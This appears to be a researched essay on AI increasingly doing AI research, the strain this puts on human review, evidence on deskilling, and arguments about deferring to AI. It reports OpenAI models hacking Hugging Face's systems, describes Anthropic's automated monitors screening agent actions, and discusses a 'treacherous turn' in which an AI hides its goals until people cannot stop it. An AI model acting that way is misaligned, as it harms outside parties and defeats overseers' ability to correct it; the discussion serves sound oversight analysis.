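A proof that passes Lean's checks is correct whoever wrote it. Most software has no such guarantee, so someone has to judge whether new code is good enough to use. One programmer used to write the code and a colleague would read it. AI agents, systems that work through a task in many steps with little guidance, now write much of the code at some companies, including those that build AI. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has become the slowest step at Anthropic.

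### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

In September 2026 Anthropic published a prototype index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. It uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where it works without people. At AL3 the AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads" and can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At AL5 it would find a problem, decide what to do about it, develop and test a solution, and put it into use.

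According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above and none was at AL5, so people were still closely directing about two-thirds of it. In an earlier Anthropic survey, most employees said they could "fully delegate" no more than a fifth of their work to Claude.

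Anthropic based the index on internal records such as Slack messages and used its own models to rate them. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of having AI evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method. A consistent upward bias in the ratings would inflate the 26 per cent, but it could hardly explain the whole rise from under 1 per cent. The definitions are a bigger problem because AL3 and AL4 differ partly in how closely people direct the work. The index could therefore rise because Claude needed less direction or because busy staff gave it less.

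At any one time in August, about 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor examined every action before it happened and blocked about one decision in 47,000. A second automated system looked for problems afterwards. Each week it flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts for further automated review, and people received about 50 of the most serious cases. Business Today reports that one or two transcripts per 1,000 were flagged, which would mean that this system sent people about one transcript in every one or two million. Staff also supervise agents directly, but they can read only a tiny fraction of what the agents do.

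### OpenAI's research intern

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that, under human direction, can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the company's research priorities. OpenAI wants to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

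Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful agent tasks of 4 to 8 hours. That figure excludes failed tasks. If agents succeeded at 80 per cent of such tasks, for example, they would have completed fewer than 40 per cent of all tasks without help. The kind of help also matters, because confirming a choice the agent had already made takes much less skill than finding a way forward when it is stuck.

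### How much faster the work is going

Both companies have commercial reasons to report rapid progress. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says evidence about automated AI research comes almost entirely from patchy, voluntary disclosures by companies.

On 5 November, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published the results of an 11-week investigation at Anthropic, the closest outside look so far. It concluded that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI, again with great uncertainty. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that human researchers remained in control and used AI mainly as an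 assistant, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger part.

METR had much better access than other outsiders, but readers of its report can't check most of what it saw. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful for its conclusions. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made the report harder to check. He argued that publishing the details could show other developers how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

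The same investigation found that employees believed the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, which METR treated as very weak evidence. It had good reason to be wary, because in its early 2025 trial experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer over tasks when they could use AI. METR (2026) later estimated that programmers who returned for a second study took 18 per cent less time with AI, with a range from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. The second study may also have missed the people and tasks that benefited most. When METR (2026) surveyed people about the value AI added to their work, its own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they remembered the earlier gap between perceived and actual gains.

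Code counts are also inconclusive. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output, assuming each line was as good and as concise as before. Some of his colleagues disagree. Claude checked his mathematics, but no human other than Kwa did.

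### Why faster AI puts pressure on review

Suppose a project takes 100 days, and people spend 10 of them reviewing the work. If AI does the other 90 days' work instantly and the review stays the same, the project takes 10 days. It can never go more than ten times as fast, however good the AI becomes. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, and Anthropic says it has met a textbook case of it. If review takes R days and the rest of the work goes k times as fast, then

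speed-up = 100 / (R + 90/k).

| Speed of the other work | Review takes 10 days | Review takes 5 days | Review takes 1 day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times as fast | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| 10 times as fast | 5.3 | 7.1 | 10.0 |
| 100 times as fast | 9.2 | 16.9 | 52.6 |
| Instant | 10 | 20 | 100 |

Halving review time hardly speeds up a project when AI has only doubled the speed of the other work, but it doubles the speed of the whole project when the other work is instant. A company that reviewed carefully in 2024 may therefore have a much stronger reason to review less carefully in 2026, even if its staff care as much about quality as before.

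More reviewers would help only up to a point. A team that spends a tenth of its hours on review could review ten times as much work if AI took over everything else, but the team would then spend all its time reviewing.

Amdahl's law may also help explain how employees could feel 12 times as productive while the company's models improved only twice as fast. If the work that AI left unchanged had originally taken about 45 per cent of the time, making the rest 12 times as fast would only double the overall speed. The unchanged work could include waiting for experiments to run, as well as human review. The comparison is rough because METR measured progress in test scores, while the employees were guessing at their own productivity.

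### Code review at one company

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company where the pressure on review was easy to see. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed code change, which a colleague normally reviews before it goes in. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026. By the end of that period, AI was writing about 90 per cent of pull requests.

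Active developers went from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3. He and colleagues attribute only part of that increase to AI, cautiously estimating a 1.46-fold rise after allowing for company-wide changes. The typical pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers weren't simply splitting the same work into smaller pieces.

The number of pull requests at the company rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of people reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times. The table gives the share of pull requests that received each kind of review.

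| Kind of review | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

People did more reviewing in total than before. Given the growth in volume, the number of pull requests with a written human comment must have risen by roughly two-thirds, and the number that no person reviewed by about ninefold. Late in the study, the company began letting AI approve some changes.

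He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. Developers reversed a slightly smaller share of changes than before, and an AI-written change was no more likely to be followed soon by a bug fix than by a new feature. The reviews that no longer took place may have been catching very little. It may also be too early to tell, since these measures miss security holes that nobody has found yet and code that will be hard to modify in three years. The company adopted AI tools early and enthusiastically and set no limit on spending for them, so others might see smaller gains in output.

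Public code shows a similar trend, with some complications. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined software projects from 224 organisations that work on AI. A person other than the author formally reviewed about 80 per cent of pull requests with no trace of AI. The rate for those with traces of AI was typically 8 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared when the analysis weighted contributors more equally. The rate fell below 30 per cent for "fleet operators", the contributors whose work showed the strongest signs of automation, though it was already only about half in early 2024. *On Autopilot?* (2026), another study of public projects, found that most pull requests by a person working with AI closed without explicit review.

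### Research questions without a fixed target

AI agents already beat experts at some research tasks with a clear score, such as making a small language model train faster. Choosing what to investigate and recognising when an approach has failed are harder to score. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested these skills in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* using what they call shadow evaluations. They gave an agent the central question of an unpublished paper, so it couldn't look up the answer, then asked researchers who wrote the paper to grade the agent's attempt as if it were a conference submission.

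The researchers used two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personalities that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when a model is working with data unlike the data it was built for. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each question, plus computing power for experiments. They did all the engineering, running hundreds of experiments and repairing nearly every technical fault. The authors still rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

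The agents proposed hypotheses much like the ones the human authors had started with, so a lack of ideas was not the main problem. They abandoned the most ambitious hypotheses within ten hours, after testing them on small or artificial datasets. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents finished with more than half their budget for model use unspent.

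Over about fifteen rounds, the agents' own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it found many of the faults that the human experts later found. But it listed the fatal faults among many minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the research. A supervisor who told the agent on the second day that its data were too weak might have changed the outcome considerably. Kirgis and colleagues didn't test that, so we know that the agents fell short alone but not how much human help they needed.

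Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written what they were reading. They had also already answered the same questions in their own way. Repeating one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave similar results, which makes it less likely that one model's quirks explain the failure. Newer models may do better. Most of the study's collaborators had wrongly expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. It is also unclear how much AI progress depends on open-ended questions. If companies can get most of that progress by improving measurable scores, agents could speed up the field considerably without this kind of judgement.

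### The decisions people keep

People may keep making a decision because they make it better than AI would, because someone requires them to, or because nobody has changed the procedure. The reason affects how long they are likely to keep making it.

Research taste, the sense of which problem is worth pursuing and when to give up on it, still looks like a human advantage. The shadow evaluations support this, as does METR's conclusion, summarised by McCandlish, that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. But taste is a skill whose results eventually show, so AI may be able to learn it. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that AI reviewers could help train better research agents if they can reliably tell good work from bad. The team had only two papers, both poor, so they couldn't tell whether the reviewers had recognised bad work or would have rejected anything.

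Knowledge of older software may be another advantage. At the company He and colleagues studied, AI increased output by about 44 per cent in code projects created since 2022. The estimate for older projects was about 12 per cent and could be due to chance. Long-serving programmers often know why a strange piece of code is there, and an agent can't learn that from the code if nobody wrote it down. But the older projects also used older technology, which may explain the difference instead.

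Setting priorities is only partly a matter of skill. In one week of July, about 6 per cent of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research and development went to safety work. An AI system might become better than any manager at predicting what a 6 or 12 per cent share would achieve, but even a perfect forecast wouldn't be enough to decide how much progress to give up for a lower risk.

Decisions to release a model or stop training one depend mainly on authority. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI paused some training after finding that its models had hacked the systems of another company, Hugging Face. But a manager can't order a pause unless she knows that something has gone wrong, and at Anthropic automated systems choose most of the cases that people see. Even if people had to approve each release, they would still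 rely on those systems to notice the problem.

Approving routine code changes may be partly habit. At He and colleagues' company, people approved about half of all pull requests without writing anything, both before and after AI took over most of the coding. Some of these reviewers may have read every line, and others may have approved the changes without reading them. The company could test whether the approvals reduce faults by letting a random sample of changes skip them and comparing the faults that appear over the next two years. Even if the approvals made no difference to faults, reviewers learn how the software works by reading their colleagues' changes, and someone may need that knowledge when an agent can't fix a fault.

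## How reliance on AI affects skill and judgement

People gain much of their expertise from ordinary work such as reviewing code, so they may lose it, or never acquire it, once AI does that work. Researchers call the loss of a skill through reliance on a tool "deskilling". Deskilling could weaken a partnership even where the AI does the job better, because people need many of the same skills to follow the AI's work and notice its mistakes.

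### Colonoscopy with and without AI

The most discussed evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced an AI tool that marks suspicious areas on the screen, and looked only at examinations in which the doctors worked without it. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations in the three months before the tool arrived, and in 22.4 per cent of 648 examinations in the three months afterwards.

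A fall of 6 percentage points is unlikely to be chance, although the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points. It's less clear that AI caused it. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) collects the published objections. The patients in the two periods differed in ways that affect detection, and the study didn't report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel. Neither the number of adenomas per examination nor the detection of advanced growths fell significantly, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill.

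The Polish researchers told The Hospitalist they were surprised that detection rates fell more in the centres that had started with higher rates. But an unusually high rate in one period is often partly due to chance, and it tends to drop in the next period whether or not the centre uses AI.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more.

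| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect among the Polish doctors may be temporary, because they were still using AI in their other examinations. Another possibility is that the experienced Norwegian doctors, who found no more growths with AI than without it, had never come to rely on it.

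The Norwegian trial doesn't rule out deskilling. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28 to about 23 per cent, nearly as large as the fall in Poland. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The less experienced doctors were also gaining practice throughout the study, which could have hidden a loss of skill.

### Learning to program with AI

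People who are still learning a skill may be more vulnerable than those who already have it. Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested this in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, research for an Anthropic fellowship programme. They asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a library of ready-made code that none of them had used before. Half, chosen at random, could consult an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

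On the 27-mark test, the programmers with AI scored 4.15 marks lower on average, or about 15 percentage points. Anthropic's summary gives a slightly wider gap, with averages of 50 per cent with AI and 67 per cent without. The programmers with AI didn't finish significantly faster. The gap was largest on questions about finding faults in code, probably because the typical programmer without AI had run into three errors and had to fix them, while the typical programmer with AI had run into one.

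Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had worked.

| How people used the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it find and fix faults repeatedly | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
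| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

These groups are very small, and people chose their own way of working, so the high scorers may have been more curious or more capable to begin with. The quiz also came straight after a task of at most 35 minutes, so it tells us little about skills that take years to build. Still, the result casts some doubt on whether people will be able to supervise AI-written code, since the weakest area was the one supervisors need most.

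### The MIT essay study

A study from the MIT Media Lab drew more public attention but provides weaker evidence. Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) had 54 students write essays over four sessions while sensors recorded their brains' electrical activity. One group wrote unaided, another used a search engine and a third used a language model (*From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning*, 2025). The language-model group had the least connected activity across brain regions. According to *PAUSE* (2026), these students also felt the least ownership of their essays and had trouble recalling what they had written.

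*Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Stanković, Hirche and colleagues, 2026) criticises the original study's small sample, its analysis of the brain recordings, inconsistencies in the reported results and a lack of transparency about the procedure. We would also expect less brain activity in people while they have help with an essay, because they are doing less of the work. To show a loss of ability, the study would have to find that students wrote worse once the help was gone. It did find that former ChatGPT users remained less engaged when they wrote without it, but *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) notes that only 18 participants were left by that session.

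### When AI help improves unaided skill

Some trials have found that people learn more with AI. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) compares them with trials that found harm. Bastani and colleagues ran the most informative of these trials, testing two versions of a GPT-4 maths tutor on about a thousand secondary-school pupils. Pupils with an ordinary chatbot did 48 per cent better on practice problems than pupils without AI, but 17 per cent worse on a later exam taken without it. Pupils whose tutor was instructed to give hints and withhold solutions did 127 per cent better in practice, and their exam scores were not detectably different from those of pupils without AI.

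The harm seems to depend on whether the learner still does the thinking. It can't come from AI as such, because the underlying model was the same. In trials by Liu and colleagues with 1,222 participants, the loss was concentrated among people who asked for solutions instead of hints. Contractor and Reyes found that access to an assistant raised unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain lasted at least a week. People who used the assistant to explain ideas gained most, while those who had it write text lost their gains when it was taken away.

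The largest improvement Fan reports comes from a trial in which 968 people practised responding to others with empathy. The participants wrote the replies themselves, and an AI judged the replies and suggested changes. The participants improved by 0.98 standard deviations on most of the measures.

Fan considers this explanation strong but unproven, because the trials randomised what the AI offered, not how people used it. More effort also isn't always better. In a semester-long trial with 329 students, those told directly what to change were about three times as likely to revise their work as those only asked to reflect on it, and beginners often didn't know what to do with a question that asked them to reflect.

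Withholding answers may also prevent harm to learning without improving it. Pupils with the hints tutor did about as well as pupils who had no AI. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reports a similar result from an experiment that gave people feedback on how they were using an assistant. They asked the assistant for fewer answers, but their unaided scores only came close to those of people without AI. To do better than they would with practice alone, learners probably need something more, such as an immediate judgement of their own attempt.

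### Evidence over months and years

Most of these experiments lasted hours or weeks, and the longer studies are less encouraging. Barcaui (2025) gave 120 people a surprise test 45 days after they had studied a subject. Those who had used a chatbot without restrictions scored 11 percentage points lower than those who had studied traditionally.

*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cites a working paper by Strömberg and colleagues that tracked 26,811 Chinese secondary-school pupils for 30 months. After pupils adopted AI, their homework scores rose and their closed-book exam scores fell, with longer-term losses on entrance exams. Nobody assigned the pupils to use AI, so those who adopted it may have been losing interest in school already.

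Rismanchian and colleagues examined 3.2 million interactions on a learning platform over ten years. After the release of ChatGPT, students spent less time on the kinds of problem it could answer. Their scores fell on supervised tests of what they remembered and rose on unsupervised ones. A general decline in students' ability or motivation would probably have lowered both scores. The most likely explanation is that many students let AI do the work, which raised their unsupervised scores but meant they learned less.

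Teachers and employers could easily miss a loss of skill, because they mostly see work that people do with AI available. Learners also have reasons to choose the help that teaches them least. A student with an essay due in the morning, for example, will usually prefer a draft to a hint. Anthropic classified about 47 per cent of 574,740 student conversations with Claude as direct requests for an output with little further engagement, though some of those students may have had good reasons for asking that way.

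### Handing over judgement

People can also let an AI decide things for them while keeping the ability to decide for themselves. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for this in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week of December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic.

One paper defines a person as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not truly their own, or their actions don't fit their values. In one of its examples, a person is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI might tell her that the forest is only scrubland, or pressure her into ranking economic needs above wildlife. It might also draft a public comment that she submits although it doesn't express her view. She could still have written her own comment, so in this last case she is disempowered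 without having lost any skill.

A conversation rarely shows what someone's values are, so the researchers mainly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. Anthropic reports severe cases in about 1 in 1,300 conversations for distorted beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Mild cases were far more common, occurring in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations for each type. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and in under 1 per cent of those about software. In one pattern, people repeatedly asked what to say to someone they were attracted to, and seemed to send Claude's words unchanged.

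Users gave conversations with moderate or severe potential more favourable ratings than average. Ratings fell below average when there were signs that people had acted against their own values, and some users wrote that the message they had sent "wasn't me". People who had come to believe something false still gave high ratings, presumably because they didn't know it was false. An AI company that relied on users' immediate reactions would therefore have trouble detecting the problem, and might make it worse.

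These rates are rough. Claude Opus 4.5 classified the conversations, and its ratings were within one level of human raters' more than 95 per cent of the time, but the scale had only four levels. The researchers saw single conversations, so they usually couldn't tell what people did next. Potential for disempowerment became more common between late 2024 and late 2025 in conversations that users rated, but that may reflect a change in who gave ratings or what they were willing to discuss. Asking for advice is not in itself a sign of harm, since people reasonably defer to doctors.

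The study is still useful because it covers decisions without a correct answer, such as whether to end a relationship. These users had full authority over their decisions, and some chose to give it up.

### Harmless and harmful dependence

Losing a skill often does no harm. Sharma and colleagues give the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has satellite navigation. Similarly, a shopkeeper who has forgotten long division will still notice if her calculator shows a price of £4,000 for ten loaves of bread. If it breaks, she can buy one from another manufacturer, and if she would rather not use one, she can work slowly on paper or ask someone who remembers how.

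Dependence on AI becomes dangerous when people can't notice its errors, switch suppliers or refuse to use it. Suppose a hospital takes 20,000 chest scans a year, 200 of which show an early cancer. Its AI finds 190 of them, more than its radiologists would. Over the next 15 years, the hospital doesn't replace radiologists who retire, until nobody on the staff can read a scan. Then it buys new scanners whose images differ slightly from those the AI was trained on, and the AI finds only 160 cancers a year. The AI now misses 40 a year instead of 10, but its reports look the same as before.

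Skilled staff help only if they do enough checking. Radiologists who read every scan would probably spot some of the extra misses within months. If they checked only one in 20 of the scans the AI had passed as clear, the number of missed cancers they found would rise only from one every two years to about two a year, and they might take a long time to see a pattern.

Without radiologists, the hospital would have other ways to notice the AI's errors. It could test the AI on old scans with known outcomes, which would reveal a faulty software update but might not reveal a problem with the new scanners. It could buy a second AI, but when the two disagreed, nobody on the staff could tell which was right. Biopsies would settle some cases, but they are invasive. Otherwise, the hospital would discover the errors as the missed cancers grew.

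Whether the hospital can change supplier depends more on the market than on the staff. The hospital could use its old scans to compare rival systems, provided that several companies sell systems that don't all share the same underlying model. If only one company sells a good enough system, it can raise the price and the hospital will have to pay.

The loss of skill matters most when people need to stop using an AI. A hospital that still had radiologists could suspend a faulty AI and have them read the urgent scans, although they would be slower and make more mistakes. Without radiologists, the medical director has to either use a system she knows is faulty or leave the scans unread. She has the authority to switch the AI off, but no acceptable alternative to it. Borrowing radiologists from another hospital would help, unless other hospitals had also stopped employing them. Each might have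 judged correctly that it could manage without radiologists as long as others kept theirs. Training new radiologists takes years and requires people who can teach them.

Keeping their diagnostic skill would give radiologists less protection against a superintelligent system. If the system found cancers from patterns that no person can see, radiologists couldn't judge its subtler decisions, though they could still recognise a gross failure and provide a basic service without it.

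### Experts who have never worked without AI

Deskilling is relatively easy to detect in people who once had the skill. In discussing medical training, *AI as Teammate* (2026) points out that earlier assessments show what they could do before, and that renewed practice should in principle restore the skill. A doctor who has always worked with AI has no earlier assessments for comparison and no lost skill to recover.

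Very little research covers such people. Even the less experienced Norwegian doctors had each done at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who trained with AI did better in later colonoscopies than those who trained conventionally. That is encouraging, but the study included only six doctors, so differences in talent could explain the result.

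Fan argues that existing data can't show whether the next generation is acquiring expertise. AI companies have records of millions of conversations but don't know what users can do without AI. Trials measure that, but with about a thousand people at most and usually over short periods. Education has helped people adapt to earlier technologies by shifting to skills that machines lacked. Students now hand some higher-level work to AI too. In the student conversations with Claude, the most common tasks were creating (39.8 per cent) and analysing (30.2 per cent).

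New experts may develop different skills that serve them just as well. Most programmers today can't write the basic instructions a processor carries out, because a program called a compiler produces them, and software is no worse for it. But compilers very rarely make mistakes, and some people still understand them well enough to fix them. It's unclear whether either condition will hold for AI systems that diagnose patients or design bridges.

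The evidence may also become harder to collect. Once every trainee uses AI, researchers will have nobody to compare them with, and examiners who trained with AI may not know which abilities to test. A doctor who begins training in 2026 could still be working in the 2060s. To learn in time whether such doctors can manage without AI, researchers would need to start comparing trainees while doctors who trained without it can still teach.

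## Arguments about who should have the final say

If an AI system had better judgment than any person on nearly every question a hospital or government faces, one argument for letting it decide would be that people already rely on expert work they haven't checked. We take medicines whose chemistry we don't know and cross bridges whose calculations we have never seen.

### The case for deferring

*Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985) is a well-known philosophical defence of deferring to experts. Hardwig believed that smoking causes lung cancer, although he didn't have the evidence himself. He also believed relativity is correct, although he had struggled with first-year calculus and thought he might never be able to follow the physics.

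Hardwig argued that it can be rational to believe something because an expert does. Suppose an expert has good reasons to believe a claim, and a layperson has good reasons to think the expert does, perhaps because the expert has spent years researching it. The layperson's reasons are evidence about the expert and add nothing to the case for the claim itself, but it is still rational for the layperson to believe it. Otherwise, Hardwig argued, we would have to conclude that the more a society knows, the less rational its members' beliefs are, because nobody can personally hold all the relevant evidence.

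He concluded that a layperson "cannot rationally refuse to defer" to someone they acknowledge as an expert. They can get a second opinion only by relying on another expert. Similarly, in the cue model, once an AI has all of a doctor's evidence, the best weight to give the doctor's own estimate is zero.

Refusing to defer to an AI can also harm other people. Suppose a committee allocates donated livers, and 900 of every 1,000 recipients are alive a year later. If an AI's allocation would keep 930 alive, letting the committee decide would mean 30 more deaths for every 1,000 transplants, which would be hard to justify to the families of those who died.

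In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom proposed a general principle that people should defer to a superintelligence's opinion whenever feasible, because it would probably be right more often than they would on most topics.

But Hardwig's argument is about what to believe, and believing an expert doesn't always mean doing what they recommend. A patient can accept her surgeon's estimate that an operation would double her chance of living five years and still decline the operation.

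Hardwig's layperson also needs good reasons to believe that the expert really is an expert. For human experts, these reasons come from their training, their reputation and what other experts think of them. A superintelligence would have no human peers, so people would have to rely mostly on its record and on other AI systems. A good record is strong evidence of a weather forecaster's skill, because we can check the forecasts within days, but it is much weaker evidence for a system that recommends 40-year pension plans.

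Deference between people is usually mutual, and its defenders justify it on those grounds, according to anotherpanacea's *Against Deference* (2010). A surgeon relies on her accountant, and he relies on her when his appendix bursts, so each has a reason to treat the other well. A superintelligence would not need to defer to the people who deferred to it, so they would lose that protection even if its advice were excellent.

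### Goals that people can't see

An adviser can be highly skilled and still not be on our side. *Living with Ignorance* discusses experts whose financial, professional or personal interests don't fully match those of the people relying on them. A roofer who says a house needs a new roof may know far more about roofs than the owner, but he has a reason to exaggerate. Proof of his skill doesn't remove the owner's doubt, because a skilled roofer could invent a more convincing fault.

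An AI system's training may have given it goals that its developers didn't intend. Bostrom describes a "treacherous turn", in which a system behaves well while people can still stop it and pursues its own goals once they can't. If that is possible, years of good behaviour don't prove that a system is safe.

John Danaher compares this reasoning to sceptical theism, the view that an evil that looks pointless may not be, because God could have reasons beyond human understanding. In a summary for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, he notes that critics think this view severely undermines what we can claim to know, and he sees a similar problem in the argument about AI. If good behaviour were no evidence of good goals, nobody could ever have grounds to trust an AI, however safe it was. People could also excuse an AI that seemed to be doing harm by saying that its reasons were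 beyond us.

A more moderate version of the worry avoids these problems. Good behaviour is some evidence of good goals, but weaker evidence when the system could gain by waiting to act on bad ones. The power to overrule the system then works like insurance. In the liver example, letting the committee decide loses 30 lives per 1,000 transplants. It would save as many lives on average as it loses if there were a 5 per cent chance that the AI's hidden goals would lead to 600 deaths per 1,000 transplants, and the committee would prevent them.

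This is a good reason to keep people in charge of systems whose goals nobody can verify. But human control offers no protection if people wouldn't notice that something was wrong, and experiments on judging stronger systems give only limited confidence that they would. The protection would become unnecessary if researchers found a reliable way to verify an AI's goals.

### Whether self-government matters in itself

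Danaher's argument in *The Threat of Algocracy* would still apply if everyone knew that the AI's goals were good. By "algocracy" he means a system of government in which computer algorithms organise the information used to make decisions, and so shape and limit what people can do within the system. An algocracy doesn't require a machine to seize power, and officials may still sign the decisions.

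Danaher is concerned with legitimacy, which a decision-making process needs to have rightful authority over people. Some philosophers think a process is legitimate if it produces good outcomes, and others think legitimacy depends on how the process treats people. Danaher thinks both matter. If only outcomes counted, a court might be justified in treating witnesses cruelly to make its verdicts more accurate. But considering only the process would make a respectful procedure legitimate even if it led to clearly bad decisions.

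His argument runs as follows:

1. Legitimate decision-making procedures must allow people to take part in them and understand them.
2. Increasing reliance on algorithms limits people's ability to do either.
3. Relying on algorithms therefore threatens legitimacy.

Danaher modelled this on David Estlund's argument about "epistocracy", or rule by those who know most. If good outcomes are what make a government legitimate, and some people are better at achieving them, it seems to follow that those people should rule. Estlund rejects that conclusion because a government has to justify itself in terms the people it governs can understand.

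The argument depends on how much people need to understand. If a tax office uses an algorithm to choose whom to audit, for example, Danaher thinks citizens should be able to examine and challenge the factors it uses. They don't need to know every detail, but knowing that the algorithm tends to find tax evaders isn't enough.

Danaher recognises that blocking such systems would have drawbacks. An understaffed tax office might catch far more evasion with an algorithm. Tal Zarsky has argued that automation could also protect minorities from officials' unconscious bias, although Danaher notes that programmers can build the same bias into the software. He thinks the loss of understanding should be weighed against these benefits, so a sufficiently good AI could be worth that loss.

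*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* (2025) argues that opaque government is illegitimate only when the opacity leads to violations of the public's rights or of obligations to the public. A minister who hides her reasons, for example, fails in her duty to account for what she does. An algorithm doesn't seem to have such duties, so the paper concludes that critics of rule by algorithm need a different argument. This may be right about the algorithm, but ministers who choose to rely on it still owe the public an explanation.

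One argument for leaving the final say with people draws on colonial rule. Even if a colony's foreign administrators had been honest and had run its hospitals better than local people could, its inhabitants would still have had good reason to object. They could have objected that the foreigners treated them as inferiors, which an AI that governed everyone equally need not do. But they could also have objected that the laws weren't theirs, and people governed by an AI could say the same.

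The importance of deciding for oneself seems to depend on the decision. A competent adult can refuse a life-saving operation, and most people think her doctor should accept that even if he knows better. The liver committee decides whether other people live, so its members' wish to decide for themselves matters much less.

People can also govern themselves by delegating decisions. Many parliaments have let an independent central bank set interest rates, but they could take that power back. Delegating decisions to a superintelligence might be similar if people chose it and could still reverse the choice.

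### Advice about right and wrong

Many people would take an AI's word about the dose of a drug but hesitate to take its word that euthanasia is wrong. Yet Bostrom (2006) points out in *Ethical issues in advanced artificial intelligence* that a superintelligence could easily surpass people at ethics, to the extent that ethics is a matter of thinking well.

Suppose a woman stops eating octopus because an AI she trusts says it is wrong. The AI may be right, but she can't explain why eating octopus is wrong or tell whether the same goes for squid. The philosopher Alison Hills argued in 2009 that accepting someone's word on a moral question can give us knowledge but not this kind of understanding, which we need to do the right thing for the right reasons.

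That is a real loss, but it doesn't affect the octopus. When a mistake would seriously hurt someone else, ignoring better advice for the sake of one's own moral understanding seems self-indulgent. The AI might also be able to explain its reasons well enough for her to accept them herself, and then she would no longer be deferring. Hills's objection therefore matters most when people can't follow the explanation.

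It is also harder to tell who is good at ethics than who is good at astronomy. Anyone can check an astronomer's prediction of an eclipse by looking up at the right time. If an AI recommended something that nearly everyone found monstrous, people would have no comparable way to check whether it was mistaken or understood ethics better than they did. Their disagreement wouldn't prove it wrong, because many people once thought slavery was acceptable.

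### People choose the ends, AI chooses the means

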